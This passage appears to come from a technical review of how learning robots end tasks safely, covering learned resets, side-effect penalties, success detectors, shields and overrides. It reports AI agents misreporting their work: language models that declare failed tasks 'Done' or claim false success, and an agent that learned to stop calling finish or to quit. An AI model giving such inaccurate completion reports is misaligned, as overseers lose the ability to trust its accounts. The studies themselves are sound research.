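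More caution sometimes reduced manual resets with little or no loss of reward. Raising the pusher's threshold to 80 reduced manual resets by a third with almost no loss of reward. Allowing four attempts at a return instead of one reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, but also lowered the task reward by less than a quarter. For the cheetah, extra attempts brought manual resets close to zero without changing the reward.

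The ball task shows that a robot can behave perfectly after it succeeds yet learn little from doing so. Without any resets, a learner with only a forward policy eventually caught the ball and then kept it in the cup, which earned the maximum reward at every step. It therefore got no more practice at catching, and failed when it started with the ball below the cup. The learner with a reset policy kept taking the ball out, and learned to catch it.

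### How the return changes the attempt

A robot usually receives an end-state reward after it succeeds, but an early-abort check applies the same safety test to every action before that. With this check, an arm handling cups would not reach into a corner of the shelf if its reset policy was predicted to get stuck there. In one small grid test, the learner could finish at either of two goals, one of which was a trap with no way out. Aborts happened mainly beside the trap and kept the learner out of it.

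Eysenbach and colleagues note that the forward policy had no preference between the two goals. In their published algorithm, an abort adds no penalty to the forward policy's reward. The blocked action also never produces a training example, so the policy's estimate of its value remains a guess, possibly a high one. Aborts affect the policy only indirectly, by limiting its practice to routes from which a return looks possible, and it becomes good at those. An engineer who installed the forward policy without the abort check could therefore lose much of the caution seen in training. Keeping the check running would preserve it. Penalising each abort might teach the forward policy to avoid states with no likely return even without the check, but the experiments did not include this.

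The check can also stop a robot from learning. Early in training, the reset policy can return from very few places, so a high threshold confines the robot to them. In another grid test, learners that aborted when the average or the lowest estimate fell below the threshold failed to solve the task at high thresholds. Only learners that waited for every estimate to fall below the threshold explored efficiently.

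The design assumes that the robot can return to the starting state from at least one of the states that earn the highest task reward. This rules out irreversible tasks such as cutting bread or gluing a handle, at least if returning to the starting state means restoring the bread and the handle too.

### What later robots kept

*Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single reset policy with several tasks that prepare the scene for one another. If a robot hand drops an object while turning it, the next task is to push the object back to the centre of the table, and the one after that is to pick it up. A real four-fingered hand trained this way for more than 60 hours without human intervention. The researchers argued that earlier learned resets had not scaled to such complex manipulation because a robust reset is hard to learn.

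In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built real robot stations that test other people's policies around the clock. After each trial, a reset policy undoes what the tested policy did. It learned to do this by imitating about 100 human demonstrations rather than by trial and error. A separate classifier checks whether the reset worked, a step that Eysenbach and colleagues had identified as difficult on real robots. If several attempts fail, the station calls a person, which happened about three times in 24 hours.

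*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also runs a check before each action, but it predicts safety violations, such as excessive force, instead of failure to return. The recovery policy takes over when the check predicts a violation or has too little data to be reliable. This policy, trained beforehand on human demonstrations, moves the robot to a lower-risk region instead of the starting state, then gives control back. In two simulated tasks and a real USB insertion, the system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery method.

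The learned return did poorly in a recent comparison. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large pretrained models on simulated pick-and-place tasks, resetting the scene only once every 32 tasks. Training the model to also move objects back to valid positions worked no better than the scheduled resets alone, whereas adding scripted resets of unrecoverable scenes raised success from 14% to 64%. They explain that moving an object back was as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot could get stuck while practising it. Their version apparently had no early aborts, so the result is evidence against the learned return more than against the check.

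Returning only the arm, and not the objects, worked much better. When Wu and colleagues brought the hand back to its usual pose between tasks, the success rate rose by 25 percentage points with a scene reset every four tasks, and by 10 points with one every 32. The demonstrations used to pretrain such models typically start from a fixed pose, so a model does worse when it starts from wherever the last task ended.

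Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, found the same on a small real arm that alternately puts a cube in a tray and takes it out again. The placing policy worked when run by itself but failed all five times in the loop, until they added a return to the home pose between attempts. They also tried a limit on retries in the spirit of *Leave no Trace*, where the robot called for help after two consecutive failures. The limit saved no robot time in five short sessions, in which an attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other.

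Other researchers have stopped restoring the scene. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. They instead used a vision-language model to choose a task that was feasible in the scene left by the last attempt, favouring tasks the robot often failed. One run completed 456 episodes in six hours with 30 human interventions. Average success on eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%.

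Returning the arm and restoring the scene have become separate problems, and the first is far easier. *Leave no Trace* treated both as part of reaching the starting state, but in *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "reset-to-home" command runs an ordinary controller that moves the arm back to its starting pose.

### Putting the vase back

The distinction also matters for safety, because returning objects to their starting places undoes the task. The pusher's reset policy is rewarded for pushing the puck back from the goal. That is useful in training, but if a robot arm ran such a policy after its last job of putting a cup on a shelf, it would take the cup off again.

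With two policies, at least the forward policy gains nothing when its work is undone. If a designer gives both rewards to one policy, that policy can gain from undoing its own work. Suppose the cup arm earns 1 for placing the cup, which takes 10 steps, and then loses 0.01 for each step the cup spends away from its starting place. With 40 steps left, leaving the cup on the shelf gives a total of 0.60. Carrying it back takes 10 steps and gives 0.90, so the best policy is to place the cup and then carry it back.

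Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this *offsetting*. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and a simulated agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. At each step, the agent is also penalized according to how much the world differs from a *baseline*, which here is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized for having saved it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

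Penalties based on the starting state, which the researchers associate with learned reset policies, did not have this effect on the belt, because the vase was intact at the start and could not be restored once broken. But in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, doing nothing leaves everything as it was at the start. The starting-state and inaction baselines are then the same, so the cup arm has an incentive to put the cup back under either one.

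When other things move, using the starting state as the reference can also lead an agent to prevent or undo changes it didn't cause. In a second example, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Agents penalised when states became harder to reach than they were at the start took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. A household robot rewarded for restoring the room might similarly put a chair back after somebody had moved it.

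### Changing the baseline, or leaving objects out

Krakovna and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The first is a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the present state with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, at the moment it does so. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, and putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty. The second part accounts for delayed effects by simulating what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more.

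The second part measures how large a change is. With s_t as the present state and s′_t as the baseline, the basic form of *relative reachability* is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, and R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already in y and falls as the number of steps from x to y grows. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states. Breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one, whereas a test of whether the starting state is still reachable has the same result for both. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *Leave no Trace* has a similar limitation. It treats a broken wine glass and a block pushed out of reach as equally bad, since each needs one manual reset.

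In the vase test, none of the penalties that used the stepwise baseline led the agent to put the vase back. But this baseline would not make the cup arm return to its starting position. Once the hand is beside the cup, doing nothing leaves it there, so the arm is not penalised for staying. Krakovna described a similar weakness in a 2020 post, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*. An agent that has to go to a shop opens the front door, and from then on the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it.

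A more direct solution to the arm's problem is to base the end-state reward only on the robot's own body, as the patient-transfer robot's reset reward does. The arm then earns reward for withdrawing and nothing for moving the cup. Computing this reward takes only the joint angles, while exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond small grid worlds. The restriction works less well when the task is to move the robot itself. The cheetah's reset policy is rewarded only for the state of its body, yet it still runs back the way it came.

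A body-only reward also ignores damage. An arm that knocks the cup over while withdrawing loses no reward unless the designer adds a gate, and a drawer that the robot opened only to fetch the cup stays open. For cases like the drawer, Krakovna's post suggests returning to the baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, and giving the task reward in every state where the task is complete. If the cup arm earned 0.05 for each step with the cup on the shelf, instead of the single reward of 1, the remaining 40 steps would be worth 1.6 after the penalty of 0.01 per step. Taking the cup back would lose nearly all of that, but closing the drawer would still reduce the penalty.

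## A robot agent that solved the task and did not stop

Outside simulation, a robot usually has to judge from its cameras whether its task is done, and it can mistake an unfinished task for a finished one or the reverse. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that must make this judgement itself. Late in training, the agent became much worse at stopping but stayed about as good at the tasks.

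The agent is a fairly small vision-language model that controls a simulated arm by writing short programs. It can call 22 basic functions, such as taking a picture, measuring an object or moving the hand, and each call returns a line of text about what physically happened. Writing a program and getting its results counts as one request, and an episode allows 60. The agent calls a function named finish to declare that it is done. In one successful episode, it released a bowl on a plate, raised its hand 14 centimetres and waited a second. It then took a new picture, measured the bowl as 1.7 centimetres off centre, within the 2-centimetre tolerance, and called finish.

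Fan and colleagues use two measures of success. *Host success* requires the objects to be in the right state at the end of the episode. *Strict success* also requires the agent to end the episode by calling finish, because a robot that never declares completion is of no practical use. Neither measure depends on where the arm ends up.

### The reward for finishing

The main part of the reward comes at the end of the episode.

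| How the episode ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task done, agent calls finish | 1 |
| Task done, agent does not call finish | 0.25 |
| Task not done, agent stops without calling finish | 0 |
| Task not done, budget runs out | −0.1 |
| Task not done, agent calls finish | −0.3 |

Once the task is done, the agent also loses 0.005 for each further request and 0.008 for each physical action, up to a total of 0.45. If the goals hold for 15 requests in a row without a call to finish, training ends the episode and counts it as a missed finish. Without the penalty after success, the rate of missed finishes rose to about 20%.

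An agent that spends those 15 requests only looking loses 0.075, so it ends with about 0.18 instead of nearly 1. Finishing is clearly better over the whole episode, but the agent loses only 0.005 for one more look and 0.3 for a false finish. Suppose looking always shows correctly whether the task is done, and the agent would stop for a reward of 0 if it found the task undone. Looking again is then worthwhile whenever the agent is less than about 98.4% sure. The agent also had good reason for doubt, since 85 of a sample of 274 of its measurements were of the wrong object or off by more than 2 centimetres.

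The penalty for physical actions after success also applies to withdrawing the arm, so raising the hand from the bowl is penalized by 0.008 if the simulator already counts the task as done. A designer who added an end-state reward would have to exempt the withdrawal from this penalty or make the reward large enough to outweigh it.

### How the agent stopped finishing

The table shows results from 240 test episodes at different stages of reinforcement learning. The agent had first learned to imitate recorded episodes.

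| Stage | Task done | Task done and finish called | False finishes | Missed finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 133 | 125 | 17 | 8 |
| Round 128 | 174 | 159 | 10 | 15 |
| Round 300 | 177 | 162 | 5 | 15 |

The agent learned to solve more tasks and made fewer false finish declarations, but it also failed more often to call finish after solving a task. After about round 340, these missed finishes became the main problem. In a separate set of 80 episodes for each saved version, host success held at about 65% while strict success fell from about 60% to 44%. False finishes stayed rare. In the episodes with missed finishes, the agent kept measuring and photographing the solved scene until its requests ran out. On a different benchmark, the version from round 400 called finish in only 13 to 15 of 250 episodes.

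Part of the explanation lies in how training assigned credit to individual requests. A second network, the *critic*, used the simulator's exact state to estimate the probability that the task would be done at the end. Each request earned the change in this estimate, minus any costs. A good grasp raised the estimate, while taking a picture left it almost unchanged. This helped the agent learn to handle objects, and removing it lowered host success by 7.1 percentage points after 128 rounds. But the critic was predicting host success, which doesn't depend on finish. Once the bowl was on the plate, its estimate was about 1 and stayed there. Ignoring the small costs, the credit for each choice was then roughly:

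- another check: 1 − 1 = 0
- calling finish: 1 − 1 = 0
- the last request before a missed finish: 0.25 − 1 = −0.75

Checking again and finishing therefore looked almost equally good when the agent had to choose. Training passed the −0.75 back to earlier requests, but multiplied it by 0.9 at each step, so a check 14 requests before the end received only 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, of it. Training also compared the total rewards of four attempts from the same starting state. That comparison favours finishing if some attempts finish, but gives almost no signal if all four solve the task and none finishes.

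Fan and colleagues name three causes of the drift: a missed finish still earned a reward of 0.25, the penalty after success was capped, and the critic valued every state after success at about 1. The cap probably mattered little because the penalty per request was small. The agent would have needed about 47 physical actions to reach the cap within 15 requests.

Fan and colleagues suggest making "success and finished" a separate target. If the critic predicted this instead, and the agent finished in only 60% of solved scenes, the estimate for a solved scene would be about 0.6. Calling finish would then receive a credit of about 0.4, while another check would still receive about 0. If the agent finished less often, the estimate would fall and the credit for finishing would grow, which should counteract the drift. The household benchmarks did something similar by including the return to rest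 in the success condition, and a designer could also add a withdrawn arm to this target. Fan and colleagues did not test the remedy and instead used the version from round 300, before strict success fell.

A different version of the training failed in the opposite way. It replaced the critic with a success predictor that used the agent's own internal state and left out the costs. When an episode was going badly, the agent learned to stop without calling finish, since a reward of 0 was better than −0.1 or −0.3. It then began to do the same in episodes where it could have succeeded, and by round 116 it quit every time.

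### What each detection error does

Every end-state reward and safe-state controller needs some form of success detector, and the *CaPtain* agent acts as its own. A *false positive* occurs when the detector reports success but the task is not done. During training, false positives in the reward teach the robot to withdraw from unfinished work, and may teach it to seek out whatever triggers them. In use, they make the robot withdraw too early. A *false negative* occurs when the detector misses a real success. The robot then gets no reward for withdrawing during training, or keeps acting when in use.

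Stopping a task early can itself be dangerous. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), policies took over forbidden tasks already under way. Some left the task unfinished, as intended, but dropped the bottle they were holding. An arm that opens its gripper as part of returning home would also drop what it was holding after a false positive.

A robot that keeps moving after it completes a task can undo its work. *World-Env* (2025) describes a robot that put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, failed to stop, and spoiled the result with its further movements. In *From Knowing to Doing Precisely*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that stops the robot when the camera image closely resembles a stored image of an earlier success. Alone, the detector raised the success rate on one set of simulated tasks from 83.2% to 85.6%. Added to a method for correcting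 inaccurate movements, it raised the rate from 87.4% to 91.2%. The researchers attribute the gain to fewer timeouts, so the results do not show how many objects the robot would otherwise have disturbed.

A detector that runs at every step has many chances to fire by mistake. If the cup arm needs 40 steps to place the cup, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of a false positive at each one, it will fire too early in about a third of attempts. One remedy is to wait for several positive results in a row. *SEES* (2026) uses a counter that returns to zero whenever the predicted probability of completion falls below a threshold. This filters out brief errors but makes the robot stop later. It helps less if the camera has a bad view and the detector makes the same mistake at every step.

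### Completing a task and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored task completion and reporting separately for 20 models in 1,000 simulated household episodes. The models saw only first-person camera images and had to end each episode with a report on the state of the task. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B completed 39.9%, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 both completed the task and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B.

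InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, and in 201 of those it used up its steps without reporting. After reaching the goal, it mostly moved around. In the ten models studied in detail, correct reports came on average within two steps of success, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped much.

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress towards the goal, so a slightly stricter threshold would not catch them.

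Chen and colleagues then told the models when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. For four models, the share of tasks both completed and correctly reported rose by 12 to 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, like the *CaPtain* agent, made fewer errors of one kind but more of another. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points, and overall success rose by only 0.9 points.

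Newer models still declare failed tasks done. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models operate a simulated two-armed robot through a control panel with "Done" and "Give up" buttons. A false "Done" ended 24% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs and 56% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the other three models fell in between. In nearly all the other failed runs, the model gave up. The step limit accounted for at most 4%.

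The reliability of a "Done" also depends on how often the model succeeds. In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 27% of robot runs and GPT-6 Astra in 26%. If the same shares apply in that test and every successful run ended with "Done", about 60% of Claude Opus 5.5's "Done" declarations were false, as were about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's. A controller that withdrew the arm at every "Done" would often leave the task unfinished.

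A robot should also end in a safe configuration when the agent gives up. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra gave up in more than half of all its robot runs, possibly with a block still in the gripper. An end-state reward that requires success is zero in those runs, and a controller triggered only by success never starts.

### Predicting the stop with the movement

Models can learn to stop well when their training includes examples of stopping. In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026), a model that plans routes through simple grid puzzles received extra training with a stop signal at the end of each solved task. It then stopped at the right moment in 92.5% of cases on one puzzle and 97.0% on the other. Most of its errors were late stops on the first puzzle and early stops on the second. Success is much harder to judge from a robot's cameras than from a grid.

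Another option is to write down the goal before starting. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compared two ways for a language model to end a plan. In one, the model predicted the goal conditions in advance, such as a red box being on a rack, and the planner checked whether its plan met them. In the other, the model scored a "stop" option at every step. Predicting the goal conditions gave 10% higher success over 120 experiments, but it suits only goals that can be stated as such conditions.

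Some vision-language-action models now predict whether a task is complete as well as how to move. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds two numbers to each predicted action, a stop signal and a failure signal. A high stop signal with a low failure signal means success, while two high signals mean a failure the robot cannot recover from. A designer could use these signals to have the robot withdraw normally after success and more cautiously after failure. The table compares the same base model with and without the signals, using average task scores out of 10 over 30 trials on real robots.

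| Task | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| Insert flower | 5.67 | 8.33 |
| Capsule toy | 8.40 | 8.57 |
| Insert pen | 6.87 | 8.60 |
| Make candied fruit skewer | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| Open drawer | 5.40 | 7.90 |

The signals were also fairly accurate. Recognition of the final outcome within a three-second window scored between 90% and 100%, depending on the task.

But better stopping does not seem to explain the higher task scores. In the flower task, the gain came mainly from letting the signals guide the movements. When the researchers blocked this influence, the model recognized outcomes just as well, but its score fell almost to that of the base model. When they forced the failure signal to stay high, the arm made repeated upward recovery motions, so a false failure signal could keep a robot moving. In simulation, the gain was small, from 32.67% to 34.76% success over 4,500 trials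 for each model.

*SeqVLA* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2025) used a completion signal to move a real two-armed robot from one step to the next as it packed salad and sweets. At each point, the model estimates the probability that it should continue with the current step. When this probability falls below 0.2, the robot stops, returns to its home pose and starts the next step. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot rarely stopped, while thresholds that were too high made it stop early.

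The training labels counted a step as complete only when the object was in the container and the gripper was fully open and not touching the container. The completion signal therefore covers part of a safe configuration, and if it is right, the robot starts its return home with an empty gripper. The robot no longer repeated steps or did them in the wrong order, as the base model often had. But the base model had learned from recordings of the whole job and did not return home between steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the completion signal.

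## Safe-state controllers written by hand

An engineer can write a program that moves the robot's arm to a stored posture once a success detector fires, so the robot does not have to learn to withdraw. This *scripted ending* runs once, after the learned policy has finished, and does the same job as an end-state reward. A hand-written controller can also act as an *override*, which checks the robot continuously and can take control from the policy at any moment, usually to stop the robot. It protects people before the task succeeds as well as after, and if it runs during training, it affects what the policy learns.

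### Scripted endings

In the crudest example, *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* ends tests of the policy that handles the whole chore with a single command that forces the gripper open. This is enough to score a placement, but it would also drop an object that the arm was still carrying.

A more capable script can fix problems the policy leaves behind. In the 2023 MIT thesis *Towards Stable Reinforcement Learning in Non-Episodic Tasks*, Karnik examined why policies fail at the household chores in the Habitat benchmark. They failed partly because objects did not stay where the robot had put them and the task planner could not recover from a skill's mistakes.

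Karnik considered two remedies. The first changed the learning objective so that an object had to stay at its goal for longer before the task could end. This resembles an end-state reward because the steps after the first success also count. The second kept the learned policy unchanged and followed it with a controller that uses *inverse kinematics*, the calculation of joint angles that put the hand at a chosen position. On SetTable, a chore that involves fetching objects from a closed drawer and a closed fridge, the controller raised the success rate from 41.8% to 65.3%, which removes about 40% of the failures. Karnik's abstract gives no figure for the longer hold, so the two remedies can't be compared from it.

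The gain is also weak evidence about safe endings, because the controller corrects placement errors as well as ending the task. Under Habitat's original rules, success on a whole chore depends only on where the objects are, so a controller that only returned the arm to its home position could hardly have raised the success rate by 23 points.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to script resets for real two-armed robots. The reset programs combine existing tools for finding objects in camera images, tracking their positions and planning collision-free movements. In one task, the robot seats a graphics card in a motherboard slot. The reset program then locates the board and the slot, grips the card, confirms the grip from the gripper's torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. People assess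 the programs during a one-time set-up, after which the programs stay fixed while the policy learns.

Unlike an end-state reward that requires success, the reset also covers failed attempts, including any in which the robot leaves its permitted range of positions and movements, which the system treats as an immediate failure. The reset stops just before the hardest part of the task, for example with the robot about to insert a pin, so that practice concentrates on that part. This is not a safe configuration. Like the learned resets, it also undoes the task, here by taking the card out of its slot. To get a safe ending, someone could keep the tools and change the target, so that the program empties the gripper and brings the arm home without touching the finished work.

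A scripted return can also serve as a step in recovering from errors. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a robot that pours liquids, grains and small solids. A language model chooses among prepared skills, and the system sends the arm only movements it can perform without a collision. After an error, the system returns the arm to a safe pose and retries. Its designers compared it with a scripted policy and a less structured language model, tested the recovery steps separately, and concluded that the full framework makes the robot more reliable.

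### Stop categories

Overrides on industrial machines usually stop the machine, which is simpler than a retreat. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under control | Off, once the machine is at rest |
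| 2 | The motors brake the machine under control | On |

In a category 0 stop, brakes and friction bring the arm to rest, so it may leave its planned path or sag slightly before the brakes engage. In a category 1 stop, the arm can brake along its planned path. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly, but the motors still have power, so a fault could set it moving again. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

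ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, applies these categories. Its 2025 edition has one part for robots as manufacturers supply them and another for complete applications and work cells. The standard distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. A protective stop may leave the motors powered if a safety function monitors that the robot stays still. The standard also sets reliability requirements for the safety functions. Where people share the robot's space, the robot may have to slow down and stop before anyone can reach it, or limit the force of any contact.

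These functions stop the robot wherever it is, even if it is holding a person in mid-air, as AIREC does during a transfer.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a general design for overrides called the *Simplex architecture*. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and decision logic that switches between them. The complex controller runs the system inside the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. If the next step might take the system out of this region, the decision logic switches to the simple controller.

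For an arm moving towards a person, the simple controller could brake. An arm with speed v and braking deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 1 metre per second and 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 centimetres. If the person is standing still 12 centimetres away, the policy may keep control. At 1.2 metres per second the arm needs 14.4 centimetres, so the braking controller should already have taken over. A real check also has to allow for the person's movement and the time until the next check.

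This design suits learned policies because the guarantee does not depend on the complex controller, which can be any neural network. But the engineer must work out the recovery region, which requires a good model of the robot and its surroundings.

### Keeping a verified stop available

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied the same principle to a simulated six-joint arm on a table where a person is working. The policy chooses a new target posture every 0.2 seconds. Every 4 milliseconds, a separate program called a *shield* does the following:

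1. It plans the next step towards the target, followed by a complete braking movement.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through before coming to rest, and the space that the person could reach in that time.
3. It allows the step only if the two spaces do not overlap at any moment.
4. Otherwise, it runs the last braking movement that it verified.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards, and if it cannot find a new way to stop, it uses the one it already has. The arm can therefore always stop before the person reaches it.

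The shield deliberately brakes the arm's joints harder than they accelerate in normal movement. It can slow them at up to 10 radians per second squared, while the normal limit is 2. A joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second therefore stops in about 0.23 seconds. The proof assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, so someone could cover about 45 centimetres in that time. With the normal limits, the joint would need about 1.13 seconds and the person could cover 2.3 metres, so the arm would have to stop whenever anyone was within that distance.

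In tests with random target postures, the arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. It reached its target about 65% of the time either way. In a second test, the person blocked the shortest route. The unshielded arm never learned to go round and still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training. The shielded arm could keep practising because no collision cut its episodes short, and it learned to reach its target.

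About 10% of the shielded episodes in the first test ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions because the arm was at rest. The simulated person followed a recording and could not avoid the arm, but the collisions still show that stopping does not always leave the arm in a safe configuration. An arm that had withdrawn from the person's working area would have been less likely to be in the way.

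Later work on the shield kept the same structure. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a version that checks the combined movement separately for each time interval, robot link and part of the human body. It also repeats the finding that a shield restricts the robot less when it runs more often than the policy acts. A shield that checked only once per action would have to approve the full 0.2 seconds of movement in advance, allowing for everything the person might do in that time.

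### Robots that cannot simply stop

The induction depends on a stopped robot staying safe. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a case where a stopped robot can become unsafe. In a simulated game, a small wheeled robot has to press the correct button and avoid the others. As soon as the robot touches the correct button, that button can become forbidden, so a robot standing still on it is breaking a rule. The researchers had to leave the button rule out of the shield. A household robot would have a similar problem if it stopped in a doorway and someone then tried to close the door.

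This problem is more serious for a humanoid, which falls over without power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance, with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. The paper defines the *stoppability* of a state as the probability that this controller reaches the stance within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision.

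Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a humanoid, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it. They took states from the robot's normal work, ran the fallback controller from each one in simulation and recorded whether it succeeded. Most states were easy to stop from, so later rounds concentrated on those where the network's predictions were poor. The network then ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. In Simplex terms, the decision logic is now learned. The fallback stays fixed, although the researchers call it "well trained", which suggests that it was learned too.

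The network can also trigger a stop by itself when its estimate falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the stop begins when the estimated chance of success is already below 95%, and may be far below if somebody has just pushed the robot. Raising the threshold makes the robot stop sooner but interrupts more work. The most dangerous error is to classify a state as stoppable when it is not.

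Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, describes a four-legged robot that switches between two policies while it learns to walk. The parts are a mixture of learned and hand-designed:

- The *learner policy*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses where to put the feet and how often to step. A conventional controller turns these choices into motor torques.
- The *recovery policy* is also learned, from a reward for becoming stable as soon as possible.
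- The rule for starting a recovery is hand-designed. It uses quantities such as the height and tilt of the body, and the researchers adjusted it on the real robot.
- The rule for handing control back uses an approximate model of the robot's motion. The learner resumes only if the model predicts that the coming states are safe.

The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait on real hardware without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, which it had first practised in simulation. The recovery policy ends in a state from which the robot can keep walking, which makes it more useful during a task than a full stop, but that state isn't a safe configuration to leave the robot in.

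### Learning to rely on the override

An override that runs during training can keep a policy from learning to avoid unsafe commands. Suppose the policy commands the arm to move through a person, and the override stops the arm instead. A common training method stores the policy's original command with the result of the stop. In the training data, the unsafe command then leads to the same safe outcome and reward as a safe command, so training doesn't favor the safe one.

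In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight extending slightly beyond its permitted area. Their override, a *safety filter*, looks 20 steps ahead and changes each command as little as possible while keeping a safe path available. They trained some policies without the filter and others with it. The policies trained with it also started each episode in a state that the filter could keep safe, and received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 250.

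| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policies performed best with the filter and were almost useless without it. At a penalty weight of 10, the average return no longer depended on the filter, but it varied much more between tests when the filter was off. Without the filter, every version still broke the limits, though less often as the penalty grew. No version broke them in tests with the filter on.

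The first row shows the opposite problem, in which a policy trained without the filter lost about a tenth of its return when the researchers added it. On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, a policy trained with the filter scored 316.1, compared with 263.5 when the filter was added after training. An engineer who plans to use an override should therefore run it during both training and deployment.

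A fixed penalty for each intervention is hard to tune. In the button game, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the robot put avoiding the shield ahead of everything else, and its task performance fell drastically. The drone's penalty may have been easier to tune because it grew with the size of the correction, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The four-legged robot was also penalized whenever it needed the recovery policy. Its use of that policy fell from 20% to nearly 0% for the energy-saving walk, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for balancing on two legs.

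Thumm and colleagues got better results by changing the policy's action before the shield had to intervene. Their program checks in advance whether the robot can safely complete the whole action and then stop. If the check fails, it either tries random alternatives until one passes or moves the target to a nearby point that the robot can reach without a collision. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for targets near a person, both methods cut interventions from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%, or from about ten per 400-step episode to one. Random alternatives did not reduce the arm's performance, and moving the target reduced it only slightly. In the simulated wheeled-robot tasks, moving the target worked better because the random search often failed to find an acceptable action.

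Rare interventions do not prove that a policy has become safe without its override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a bound on the risk over a run of fixed length:

P(violation without override) ≤ P(violation with override) + P(at least one intervention)

If the override prevents every violation and intervenes in 3% of episodes, the policy alone would cause a violation in at most 3% of episodes. This bound depends on the share of episodes with an intervention, which can be much higher than the share of steps with one. If the override intervened at 0.25% of steps, independently at each step, it would intervene at least once in 63% of 400-step episodes. The policy alone could then cause violations in up to 63% of episodes, so the low per-step rate would be little reason to remove the override.

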